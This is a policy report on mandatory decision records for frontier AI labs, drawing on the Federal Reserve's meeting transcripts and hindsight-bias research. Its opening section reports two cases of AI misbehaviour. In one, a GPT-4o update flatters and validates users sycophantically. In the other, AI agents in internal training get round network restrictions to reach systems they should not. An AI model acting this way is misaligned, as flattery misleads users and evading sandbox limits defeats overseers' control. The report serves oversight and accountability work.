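# Mandatory decision records for frontier AI development and deployment

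## What a decision record is and why it must be made at the time

A decision record is a document, written before or at the moment of a decision, that states the evidence, the options, the reasons, who decided and any dissent. Central banks, governments and financial firms have long had to record some of what they do. Researchers now propose a similar duty for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. It is difficult to preserve reasons and disagreement for a later reviewer without making people guard their words or move the real discussion off the record.

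A release from April 2025 shows what such a record would be for. OpenAI had prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It ran automated evaluations, measured the reactions of a small number of users who tried the update, and had experienced staff talk to the model at length. The evaluations looked good and the users liked the update, but some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, and the model turned out to be sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. The company began a full rollback four days after the rollout had started. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that same week, OpenAI explains that it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of the testers' subjective flags alone, and acknowledges that launching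 was the wrong call.

A reviewer examining this launch two years later would need to know how many testers had misgivings, exactly what they wrote, whether anyone argued for a delay, who had the authority to decide, and what result would have changed that person's mind. OpenAI's account includes almost none of this. It identifies the decider only as "we" and the testers only as "some". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects further explanations from staff members. A model designer pointed on X to a faulty system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), while the head of model behaviour told a Reddit forum that the company had handled user feedback with too little nuance. Both explanations may be right, but they do little to show what anyone knew on the day of the launch.

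### Minutes, transcripts, logs and safety reports

Minutes and transcripts resemble decision records, but both can omit the reasons for a decision. Minutes summarise a meeting, are usually drafted afterwards, and can note that a committee approved a launch without explaining why. A verbatim transcript includes everything said in the meeting, but if the participants settled the matter beforehand in a pre-meeting, an unrecorded informal discussion, the transcript may contain neither their reasons nor their doubts.

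An automatic system log is a better record of facts, but it doesn't record reasons. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish records from a system, which show how it ran, from records about it, which cover how people commissioned, built and deployed it. They also distinguish passive recording, which software does automatically, from active recording, which requires a person to enter something, such as a programmer's message explaining a change to shared code. Software can log the minute at which a company switched on a new model for all its users, but a person has to find the time to write down why.

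A published safety report can look very like a decision record. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, with a section on the release decision. For the first time, the company had held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. It then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, and gave it only to a small number of partners for cyber defence. Its safety framework (a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached) had not required that restriction. The card even identifies the office, "Responsible Scaling Officer", that makes the final determination on how the model changes the company's risk assessment, after experts document their findings and colleagues comment.

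This is much more than OpenAI offered in 2025, but a company writes such a report for the public and in a single voice. A reviewer would also want the colleagues' comments as the officer received them, including the ones the officer rejected. Those comments matter because, as Anthropic concedes in the card, the model had outgrown many of its most objective tests, and Anthropic's judgements of capability rest increasingly on subjective evidence such as the impressions of internal users. A reviewer can reread a test score years later, but can find out how somebody weighed a set of impressions only if that person wrote it down.

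### The choices at issue

Release is the choice that outsiders see. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that it is the last of potentially hundreds, and that a record must also cover the earlier ones that made it inevitable. Five kinds of choice matter most:

- Starting a large training run, which commits the money and creates a capability that the company must then guard.
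- Using a model inside the company. Anthropic's 24-hour review belongs here, since the worry was that the model might damage internal infrastructure.
- Releasing a model, to everyone or to selected customers.
- Relaxing a safeguard, for example by exempting a customer from the filters that block dangerous questions about biology.
- Classing an incident as minor.

The decision to carry on is probably the hardest of these to catch, because it seldom feels like a decision to the people making it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got round network restrictions and reached systems they should not have. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. A duty to record the decision to carry on would have helped only if someone in May had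 recognised that there was a decision to make.

### Creation, retention, access and use

Every recording duty has four parts, which a legislator can set separately: creation, retention, access and use. Creation covers what people must write down and when. A duty to document obliges someone to create a record, whereas a company that must only keep its existing records can comply by writing nothing. Retention is how long the holder must keep the record unaltered. Access covers who may read the record and when. The custodian is the person or body that holds the record and controls access to it. There is often also a release delay, a fixed time or an event before which outsiders may not read the record. Use covers what readers may do with what they find. A use limit might let a safety investigation rely on a record but forbid an employer to discipline anyone because of it.

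Arguments about transparency often confuse creating a record with publishing it. Someone who fears publication will then object to keeping any record, when a narrower rule on access would have met the concern. The scheme that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose separates the two. It requires a detailed record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand and what they argued, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. An independent supervisor reads the full record. The public gets a summary that names the decision owner, the person who had authority to decide and who answers for the result, but only the supervisor sees the challengers' names.

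### Why later testimony is a poor substitute

Interviewing people afterwards, as courts and inquiries do, cannot fully replace a record made at the time. Some witnesses will have left the company, and others will have something to protect. A harder problem is that knowing the outcome changes what even honest witnesses believe they thought beforehand.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on this hindsight bias. Students at two Israeli universities read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told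 something false. Across six versions of the experiment, being told an outcome made it seem likelier in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, students who were told no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, and students who were told the British had won gave them 57%.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. One set of students rated the relevance of this detail at 4.3 on a seven-point scale when they knew no outcome and 5.8 when they believed the British had won.

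Telling people to disregard the outcome made little difference. Fischhoff gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had never heard it, but they still overestimated its likelihood by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know what had happened. Those who knew an outcome overestimated the others' foresight by 8.7 points. They were in roughly the position of a reviewer judging somebody else's launch. In a further study, participants were closer to the position of a witness. On the eve of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they estimated how likely various events were, and between two weeks and six months after the trips they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had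 not.

A witness's memory may shift even if they never learn how the case turned out. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* summarises an experiment in which Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) found hindsight bias in people who had learned only the true values of other items in the same field. An engineer who has worked on two newer models since the disputed launch has learned many such values.

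The size of the effect is still uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success is Chen and colleagues (2021), who repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; pooling every comparison gave them an effect of 0.12. These mixed results are a reason not to rely heavily on the figure of 10.8 points. However, Seda and colleagues used short vignettes with neutral outcomes, which is quite different from asking people to recall their own part in a failure. People recalling a failure also have motives that can affect their accounts. As Fischhoff notes, it is flattering to believe that one knew all along, while a person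 facing blame has a reason to insist that nobody could have known.

In May, after the launch, OpenAI wrote that its testers' assessments "were hinting at something important". Perhaps they were, but by OpenAI's own account nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers had been more concerned about tone and style. A remark made in April may look like a warning only in hindsight, and may have been one of many vague misgivings at the time. A contemporaneous record, made before the outcome is known, would let a reviewer check how serious the concern was.

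### Judging the decision and judging the luck

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found that outcomes affect reviewers' judgment of a decision even when the reviewers know exactly what the decider knew. They asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The students rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The bias persisted in a later experiment, where the instructions said that the physician had no more relevant information than the participants did and would not be the one operating. Of eight participants asked in the first study, seven said that outcomes should not count, although all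 seven had counted them in their ratings.

This result has held up better than Fischhoff's. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) put the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The same decision scored 1.78 when it ended well and 0.68 when it ended badly. Unlike the original students, these participants on average thought the outcome *should* count, rating its relevance above 4 on a five-point scale. A reviewer drawn from the general public may therefore not regard judging a decision by its outcome as a mistake.

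A decision record therefore removes the best excuse for an unfair review, though it cannot make a review fair by itself. Baron and Hershey grant that a bad result is legitimate evidence of a bad decision when the judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew. A reviewer with no record is in that position and may reasonably infer carelessness from disaster. Once the reviewer has the decision-maker's information, that inference is no longer justified. The record also lets reviewers examine reckless decisions that happened to turn out well, for which, as Baron and Hershey observe, nobody usually sets up a commission of inquiry.

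Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers ask whether the decider disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and took no action against the critic. The order of reading may matter too. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to the deciders' intentions before asking for a verdict weakened the bias. This suggests that a reviewer should read the decision record before the incident report.

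### Two purposes and an objection

Recording a decision serves both to let others judge it afterwards and to change how people behave beforehand. Someone who has to write a reply to the uneasy testers before a launch must work out what that reply is, and may discover that there isn't one. This is the discipline effect, in which people prepare better because others may later judge their contribution. Like the later review, it depends on the record being made at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company could log a genuine challenge after the fact, and its files would then prove that somebody heard the dissent but not that the dissent could have changed anything.

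The main objection is that the same prospect of being read later makes people say less. A tester who would happily tell a colleague that a model feels off may hesitate to put it in a file that a regulator, a plaintiff or a future boss could read. This is called the chilling effect. In the related conformity effect, people hide disagreement because being alone and wrong would harm their reputation. Others may speak candidly only in pre-meetings or in off-channel communication, meaning private or disappearing messages that stay out of the record. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed by accountability rules. If the resistance goes far enough, a company ends up with complete records that show no doubts, which could be worse than having no records because a reviewer might believe them. Withholding the challengers' names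 from the public is one attempt to prevent this. Whether people trust such a promise enough to speak freely is an empirical question, and the closest measurements come from central bankers who learned that the public would eventually read what they said.

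## The Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts and their five-year delay

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) is the part of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that sets interest rates. The Fed's seven governors and the presidents of its twelve regional banks meet eight times a year, usually over two days. Staff record what they say, and about five years later the Fed publishes a transcript that names the speakers.

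### A record in layers

The committee accounts for each decision several times, and the fuller the account, the longer the public waits for it. The Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials* describes each document:

| Document | Contents | When the public can read it | Who is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The decision | After the meeting | Voters |
| Minutes | Issues, decisions and reasons, in summary | Three weeks after the decision | Voters, but not who held which view |
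| Economic projections | Each participant's forecasts, four times a year | Summary after the meeting, individual forecasts after five years | Nobody at first, everybody after five years |
| Staff papers | Analysis and policy options prepared beforehand | After about five years | Not applicable |
| Transcript | What each person said, lightly edited | After about five years | Every speaker |

Formal dissent becomes public quickly. Ellen Meade, a former adviser to the Fed's board, told Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that the statement lists the votes and includes a sentence on why anyone dissented. But if a participant votes with the majority despite serious doubts, outsiders can't connect those doubts to a name until the transcript comes out.

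The committee's own secretariat keeps the transcripts. Its staff produce each one from the audio shortly after the meeting, editing lightly for clarity, and participants have several weeks to check it for accuracy. This review ends long before anyone knows how the decision turned out, so participants can't use hindsight to improve their remarks. Staff also delete a very small amount of confidential material from or about foreign officials, businesses and identifiable people, leaving a gap in the text each time. They may delete only what the Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure. Transcripts from before 1994 are rougher, because staff made them only to help write the minutes and no member has ever reviewed them.

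In practice the delay can reach six years, because the Fed releases a whole calendar year of transcripts at a time. It released all the 2010 transcripts in January 2016, according to *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd 2016), a history of the committee's communications. The Kansas City Fed published this history, which is kinder to the Fed than to its critics in Congress but quotes the committee's transcripts at length.

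### How the committee dropped one record and kept another

From 1936 the committee kept detailed confidential minutes that attributed views to individuals. In 1964, under pressure from Representative Wright Patman, it released the older ones, and a delay of about five years became its policy. The Freedom of Information Act then gave members of the public the right to demand government documents. The committee feared that it would have to release its detailed minutes much sooner, so in 1967 it split them in two. It released a brief list of actions after 90 days. It recorded the discussion in a Memorandum of Discussion, a narrative that could run to 100 pages and stayed closed for about five years.

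In 1975 David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown, sued for recent records and won in two courts. A subcommittee suggested publishing only the factual parts of the memorandum. Arthur Burns, then the Fed's chair, wanted to stop writing the memorandum. He worried that a version without the deliberation would make the committee look as if it sat around discussing a few facts, and that any version would attract more lawsuits. Paul Volcker, who then ran the New York Fed, said he could live without the memorandum, but he expected critics to accuse the Fed of "hiding more than we are revealing".

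The committee sided with Burns, dropped the memorandum in May 1976, and replaced it with a longer version of its published summary, full of phrases such as "a number of members felt". The summary of the January 1977 meeting was 31 pages long, while the memorandum of a meeting a year earlier was 123. The Supreme Court later sent the case back, and in 1981 the district court ruled for the committee. The dispute about access had stopped the committee from creating its best record, even though the courts never imposed the early disclosure that Burns had feared.

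Burns told staff to keep the rough transcripts they made from the tapes, in case a court ordered the committee to write memoranda for past meetings. (Todd's account of this depends on what another researcher pieced together from conversations.) Nobody ever reversed the instruction. Stephen Axilrod, the Fed's top monetary policy official until 1986, later said he had tried to get someone to approve throwing the transcripts away, but nobody would after the scandal over President Nixon's secret recordings. The transcripts stayed in locked file drawers near the chair's office. Many members knew that staff taped each meeting and recorded over the tape at the next one, but didn't know that staff kept the transcripts.

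### The discovery in 1993

Representative Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, proposed much faster disclosure, with minutes published within a week and videotapes of the meetings after about two months. In October 1993 he called the whole FOMC to a hearing and asked in advance what notes and records of its meetings existed.

Alan Greenspan, by then the Fed's chair, told his colleagues about the transcripts on a conference call on 5 October, in terms so indirect that nobody seems to have taken it in. On a second call, ten days later, they understood. Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said the members had worked for roughly fifteen years under rules that turned out to be different. Would they have spoken differently had they known? "Who knows?" he said. (Because so many of them had spoken on tape without expecting readers, researchers could later compare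 the debates before and after 1993.)

Greenspan testified on 19 October that staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes and then recorded over the tapes. He said they also prepared an unedited transcript and kept it under lock and key, but in that passage he did not mention that the transcripts went back 17 years. Gonzalez and others focused on the tapes. When Representative Maurice Hinchey asked whether recording over them meant that no permanent record existed in that form, Greenspan answered, "There is no permanent electronic record." He had begun to say that there were rough notes when Hinchey returned to the tapes.

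All of that was accurate, but his questioners still left with the wrong idea. They had asked what happened to the tape, but they needed to know whether the words survived. Within days a newsletter reported that a nearly complete set of transcripts existed. Gonzalez opened an inquiry into whether the Fed had misled Congress, and the story reached front pages nationwide. Greenspan replied that nobody could reasonably construe the testimony as misleading.

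Without the transcript of the October call, historians would have only Greenspan's 2007 memoir as evidence of when he learned about the meeting transcripts. On the call he told colleagues that he had learned about them a year earlier, in a roundabout way. In the memoir he wrote that he discovered only while preparing his testimony that staff had complete transcripts going back to the 1970s. Both accounts may be true, if he first heard of the transcripts and later found out how many there were.

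### Why five years

Greenspan thought that publishing who said what to whom would turn the meetings into "a series of bland, written presentations". Todd finds that he was at least partly right, since many members sound more formal once they know about the transcripts. But on the same October call, Greenspan said he was growing more comfortable with disclosure because the discussions would show the public that no private interest was steering policy.

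The committee had few options left in any case. The Fed's general counsel looked into destroying the old transcripts and replacing them with memoranda, but the Federal Records Act covered the documents and the National Archives had strong reservations. The Justice Department had just told agencies to presume in favour of disclosure. Gonzalez could also subpoena the transcripts and publish them himself, regardless of the delay the Fed preferred. The Fed did not hold every copy, either. In January 1994 Gonzalez's committee reported finding 3,000 pages of transcripts from 1976 to 1978 in President Ford's library.

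At a meeting on 16 November 1993, members considered releasing the transcripts after delays ranging from about five years to the government's standard 30. Lawrence Lindsey, a governor, objected that their predecessors had spoken believing their remarks were private, and wanted the old transcripts never to be released. Greenspan suggested five years because he guessed that the Justice Department would defend that delay in court. For future meetings, he proposed releasing a written memorandum after three years, since participants would know from the start that the public would eventually read their views.

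The committee agreed on a five-year delay for the old transcripts and in early 1995 adopted the same delay for new ones, although several members had thought three years would be enough. Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate, Warsh says* (2026) describes the delay as a compromise between transparency and free debate, and it does work that way today. But by Todd's account, the committee chose five years mainly because it thought that was the longest delay the Justice Department would support in litigation. Nobody had measured how long a delay people need in order to speak freely, which matters to anyone considering five years for another kind of record.

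The members also considered turning off the recorder. Greenspan told them that this was "the wrong time to turn off the tape", and others feared looking more secretive just as they were trying to look open. In 1995 Greenspan suggested taping only discussions of monetary policy, which would have excluded calls like the one before the hearing. Boehne disagreed, pointing out that the tape of that call had helped the Fed by showing there was no conspiracy. The tape had not convinced Gonzalez, even after one of his committee's staff listened to it.

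The committee adopted the five-year rule as its own policy after congressional staff told it that Congress would probably legislate if the committee did nothing. The Federal Reserve Act requires a record of the committee's votes and reasons, but not a transcript. The Office of Senator Gallego's *Fed Forward Act One Pager* (2025) criticizes the voluntary status of many of the Fed's disclosure practices, and a bill that he and Senator Tillis introduced that December would write the Fed's modern communication practices into law. The four parts of a recording duty therefore have different foundations in the case of transcripts. The committee chooses to create them and set the delay on access itself, but a statute bars it from destroying them. Once they are public, anyone may use them for any purpose.

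### The Bank of England records only the decision

The Bank of England faced almost the same question twenty years later. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, met over two days. According to the Bank's *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings*, staff taped the discussion as a backup to their notes and erased the recordings once the minutes were published. In March 2014 a parliamentary committee asked the Bank to consider keeping full transcripts. The Bank commissioned a review from Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, who listened to recordings of the Monetary Policy Committee's meetings and interviewed all its current members.

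Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England’s Monetary Policy Committee*, recommended that staff neither record nor transcribe the first day of the committee's meetings, but that a transcript of the second day be published. On the first day, members tried out explanations of the economic data, interrupted one another and dropped ideas that failed. Warsh thought that transcribing this discussion would have a chilling effect and lead to worse decisions. On the second day, each member in turn explained a vote. Publishing these explanations could do less damage because the deliberation was nearly complete, and it would hold each member to account for a personal judgement. Warsh also expected publication to have a discipline effect, encouraging members to prepare, although he had found no lack of preparation at the time.

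Warsh suggested keeping the second day's transcripts closed for five to ten years, after considering how long business cycles last and how long members serve. The Bank of England (2014) chose eight years, saying this would preserve a safe space for deliberation while strengthening accountability. It also agreed to publish the main staff papers alongside the transcripts. The rule took effect with the March 2015 meeting, so the first transcript was due in March 2023, as The Independent noted.

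The Bank's transcripts record each member's finished argument, but not how the member arrived at it. If a member argues for a rate rise on the first day and votes against one on the second, the transcript will contain the reasons for the vote. The minutes may record that some members saw a case for a rise, but a reader can't tell that this member changed sides, or whose argument was responsible. Warsh proposed fuller minutes of the first day, setting out the competing hypotheses and roughly how much weight members gave them. That would help, but members agree on the wording of those minutes line by line, so a lone objection may be softened.

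In effect, the Bank made the pre-meeting official. This is better than the usual unofficial kind in one respect: the whole committee attends, and outsiders know the discussion took place.

### Warsh's proposal for the Fed

Shortly before Warsh became Fed chair in May 2026, Reuters reported that he had advocated much the same split for the FOMC in a 2023 interview for a forthcoming book. Under his proposal, staff would tape and publish only a final decision round, where members explain their votes. Warsh said policymakers hedge on tape because they "do not want to appear wrong with the benefit of hindsight". That fear is reasonable, because people readily judge decisions by their outcomes.

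Donald Kohn, who worked on the original transcript policy as a Fed staff member and later became vice chair, partly agrees. When Reuters asked whether the transcripts had impeded discussion, he answered "Yes, to some extent", but added that members came better prepared and that the recordings help staff write the minutes. He also pointed to another cause of stiff meetings: recent chairs have sounded out their colleagues beforehand. Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, was known for this. Turning off the recorder might bring back some of the debate, as Warsh hopes, but a chair who wants to know the result in advance could still call colleagues before the meeting.

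Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed's relations with politicians, warned Reuters that suspicion would grow as soon as people heard the recorder was off. President Trump's efforts to gain more influence over the Fed make this a particularly awkward time to turn it off. If the first day went unrecorded, members would also lose the defence that Boehne valued, a tape showing that nothing improper had happened.

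Meade doubts that there is much to fix. She told Hays that meetings were wide-ranging when she left the Fed in 2021, and that people can disagree through prepared statements. Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June 2026, gives her view some support. He told reporters that the committee had enjoyed "a good family fight" over two days, even though the existing practice is to record both days.

Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, believes the Fed should publish transcripts and staff papers sooner to increase accountability, as Koroes (2026) reported in October in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*. A brief from the Mercatus Center suggests a delay of perhaps three months and calls five years "excessive secrecy". After three months, though, the same members would usually still be arguing about the same inflation figures when their remarks came out. That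 would help Congress question them, but it would leave them very little room to change their minds in private.

The five-year rule still appears to stand, as the Fed was still describing a lag of about five years in July 2026. Chairman Warsh had set up a task force on communications in June. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), he expected a review covering transcripts and minutes by the end of the year, and he declined to prejudge the result. Meade expects that a change would need at least a show of hands in the committee and some consultation with Congress.

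So far, Warsh has changed how much the Fed says at the time of its meetings. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, reported in June that Warsh had sharply cut the post-meeting statement and removed its guidance on future interest rates. In November the Fed announced that it would cut rate decisions to six meetings a year from 2028, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which mentions no change to the transcripts. If the Fed also began taping only decision rounds, a meeting without a vote might leave no transcript. Under the present rule, anything the committee said at its 2026 meetings about whether to keep recording them should become public in early 2032.

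## What publishing the transcripts did to debate and dissent

The unexpected discovery of the FOMC's transcripts in October 1993 gave researchers a natural experiment by splitting the meetings into two groups. Nearly all the speakers at the earlier meetings thought they were off the record, while those at the later ones knew they were on it.

The before-and-after comparison is imperfect. Four members had heard about the transcripts earlier, and Congress had been pressing for more openness since the autumn of 1992. Some people may therefore have started guarding their words before the news broke, which would make the measured change too small. Other changes between the two periods could bias the results in either direction. The economy recovered from a recession, President Clinton appointed more academic economists as governors, and the Fed's staff began to edit the transcripts lightly for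 readability.

### Why an audience could help or harm

Most of this research starts from the economics of career concerns. Committee members want outsiders to think they are experts, either because a future job depends on it or because they enjoy the reputation. Outsiders can't observe expertise, so they infer it from what they see members do. A published transcript shows them more, and members can respond in two ways.

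FOMC members can respond to publication by preparing better, which is the discipline effect. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) takes this part of the theory from the economist Bengt Holmström. In his model, people work harder when others can observe their output more precisely. For FOMC members, that work is mostly studying the economy in the weeks between meetings.

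Newcomers should respond more to publication than veterans, because outsiders have not yet made up their minds about newcomers. In a simple version of the model, outsiders update their opinion of a member by giving new evidence a weight of e/(h + e), where e is the precision of the evidence and h is the precision of their existing opinion. If publication raises e from 1 to 3, that weight rises from 50% to 75% for a newcomer with an h of 1, but only from 10% to 25% for a veteran with an h of 9.

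Members can also protect themselves by agreeing with everyone else, which is called the conformity effect. Able people tend to reach the same correct view, so a lone dissenter looks less able. Again, newcomers should feel this more, partly because they are less sure of their own ability. Someone who is certain of their ability may instead exaggerate a disagreement to look clever. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a "young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

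### Dissent in the room and dissent in the vote

Formal votes understate disagreement on this committee. Ellen Meade, a former Fed adviser, read the transcripts of all 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and coded what each member said about interest rates. According to the corrected figures for Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's rate proposal 11.8% of the time, and the regional presidents who had no vote that year did 19.3% of the time. Only 7.5% of the formal votes were dissents. (The original article gave the first two figures as 28% and 34%, and two other economists later pointed out the error.) Some members evidently argued for one rate and voted for another. Meade suggests that they may have thought the difference was too small to justify a public dissent, worried that frequent dissents would weaken the Fed, or felt they should support a chair who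 had to defend the decision in Congress.

Using the same codings, Meade and Stasavage (2008) concluded in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* that publishing the transcripts had also made members more reluctant to disagree in meetings. In an earlier version, Meade and Stasavage (2004) report this for opinions on both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal of where rates might go next.

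The raw counts of objections are small. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses Meade's data to compare the four years before 1993 with the four years after. It leaves out 1993 because it is hard to know what members believed that year. Voting members gave 325 opinions in the first period and 320 in the second. Their spoken objections to Greenspan's rate proposal fell from 48 to 27, with objections by governors falling from 17 to 5 and those by regional presidents from 31 to 22. Formal dissents fell more steeply, from 35 to 13.

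Gardner and Woolley, political scientists who have studied the committee over a longer period, don't think these figures settle the matter. They point out that disagreement with Greenspan was already low, that new appointments had brought in moderates, and that Greenspan may have been working harder to win agreement. With numbers this small, the departure of one or two outspoken governors could explain much of the fall.

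### Longer speeches and fewer questions

To account for turnover, Hansen and colleagues followed the same 19 people from 1989 to 1997, all of whom were on the committee when the news broke. They also looked separately at two parts of each meeting. In the first, members described the state of the economy after weeks of preparation, and Greenspan spoke relatively little. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, so they had to think more on the spot.

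The researchers counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They then sorted the discussion into 40 topics, such as inflation and trade, using software that groups words that tend to occur together. To estimate how likely a speaker was to be dissenting, they identified which topics tended to accompany the spoken objections that Meade had coded by hand.

The table gives their results for the policy discussion. The middle column is a simple comparison of the same people before and after November 1993. The right-hand column shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. Both are percentages of the average before November 1993.

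| In the policy discussion | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +29.9% | +17.3% (not significant) |
| Statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Numbers spoken | +44.6% | +77.8% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | −1.3% (not significant) | +3.5% |

On average, members spoke at greater length, took fewer turns, asked fewer questions and cited more figures. The earlier discussion of the economy changed less. Members used about 53% more numbers there, but the falls in statements and questions were too small to distinguish from chance. These changes fit Greenspan's prediction of bland, written presentations fairly well, at least for the part of the meeting where members were supposed to argue.

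Not everything in the middle column can be attributed to publication. The staff's light editing may have removed short interjections, which would reduce the number of statements even if nobody spoke differently. Monetary policy was also becoming more technical everywhere, especially after 1993, when the economist John Taylor published a formula for setting interest rates. On this measure, the average member was no less likely to dissent than before, which gives some support to the suspicion that new members explain part of the drop in Meade's data.

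### What happened to the newcomers

The comparison with veterans is more informative because it cancels out anything that affected everyone at a meeting equally, such as a recession or a new editing policy. Hansen and colleagues measured experience as years anywhere in the Federal Reserve System, including years before joining the committee.

In the discussion of the economy, newcomers responded to publication by increasing their use of numbers by 48% relative to veterans. They also spent relatively more time on data-related topics and raised subjects that their colleagues were not discussing. They appear to have prepared more. In the policy discussion, they withdrew, asking fewer questions, making fewer but longer statements, keeping to a narrower range of topics, and becoming less likely to use the language of dissent.

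Hansen and colleagues reran the analysis on the years before 1993, pretending that the change had happened in October 1990, and found almost no significant effects, as one would hope. However, the estimated effect on newcomers' use of numbers when discussing the economy was 47.5%, close to the 48% estimated for the real change. They put this down to noise, since the estimate was far from significant and other signs of quantitative talk moved the other way. They may be right, but the 47.5% estimate still makes the real one less convincing.

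The evidence on dissent is also fragile. The difference between newcomers and veterans was significant in the software's estimate, but not when the researchers used the hand-coded objections instead or sorted the discussion into 70 topics rather than 40. The drop in questions and statements is firmer evidence that newcomers held back.

### Did the committee listen to them more?

Extra preparation might be worth some loss of debate if it made newcomers' contributions more useful. Hansen and colleagues tried to measure this with an influence score modelled on PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. They used similarity of topics in place of links. A member scores higher if others, when discussing policy, dwell on topics that the member raised earlier when discussing the economy, and higher still if those others are influential themselves. A second version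 compares policy discussions at one meeting with those at the next.

After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Within a meeting the gain was 1.8% to 6.7%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and from one meeting to the next it was 0.8% to 5.5%. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect, though they do not claim that American monetary policy improved as a result.

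The gains from meeting to meeting may have another explanation. Newcomers were also keeping closer to their colleagues' topics in the policy discussion, and a committee's concerns tend to carry over, so a member who repeats the concerns of one meeting will appear to have predicted those of the next. The score within a meeting is more convincing because it starts from the discussion of the economy, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues.

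Gardner and Woolley compiled a dictionary of words and phrases that people use when giving reasons, and counted the sentences containing them in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. They found that publication had no significant effect in either direction once they allowed for who was in the chair, economic conditions, open disagreement and several other factors. The share of these sentences rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but the rise began in August 1987, when Greenspan became chair, six years before anyone was talking about publishing transcripts. Members briefly used fewer contractions such as "I'm" and "don't", and then mostly went back to using them as before.

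So publication did not stop members from giving reasons. It is harder to say whether they gave all their reasons, because a carefully prepared speech will contain plenty of reasoning words whether or not it includes the speaker's doubts. Gardner and Woolley's findings are compatible with members arguing well for positions they had already settled on.

### The meeting before the meeting

All these studies measure what people said in the recorded meeting. If the real debate moved elsewhere, the transcripts would show less disagreement even though members disagreed as much as before. Swank and colleagues built a model of how this might happen.

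Three experts must decide whether to change an interest rate. Each is either smart, and sees the right answer, or not smart, and has no better than an even chance of seeing it. Nobody knows which kind they are, and outsiders never learn whether the decision was right. They judge the experts by whether they agree, since smart experts always do. If p is the chance that any one expert is smart, outsiders who can read a transcript will revise it as follows:

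- If all three agree, each has a chance of p(1 + 2p + p²)/(1 + 3p²) of being smart.
- If one disagrees with the other two, each of the two keeps a chance of p.
- The odd one out has a chance of p(1 − p)/(1 + p).

When p is 50%, unanimity raises it to about 64%, and standing alone lowers it to about 17%. Everyone in the model has a strong reason to avoid being seen as the lone dissenter, even though nobody is vain or dishonest about the economy.

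Concern for reputation can distort decisions made in secret too. Suppose the committee should change the rate only when all three experts favour it. Outsiders who see a change will infer that all three agreed, and think better of them. The experts may then be tempted to change the rate even when only two favour it. Publishing the discussion removes this temptation, because outsiders can see what each expert thought and the decision no longer affects anyone's reputation. In the model, a committee that debates entirely in public makes the best decision available to it.

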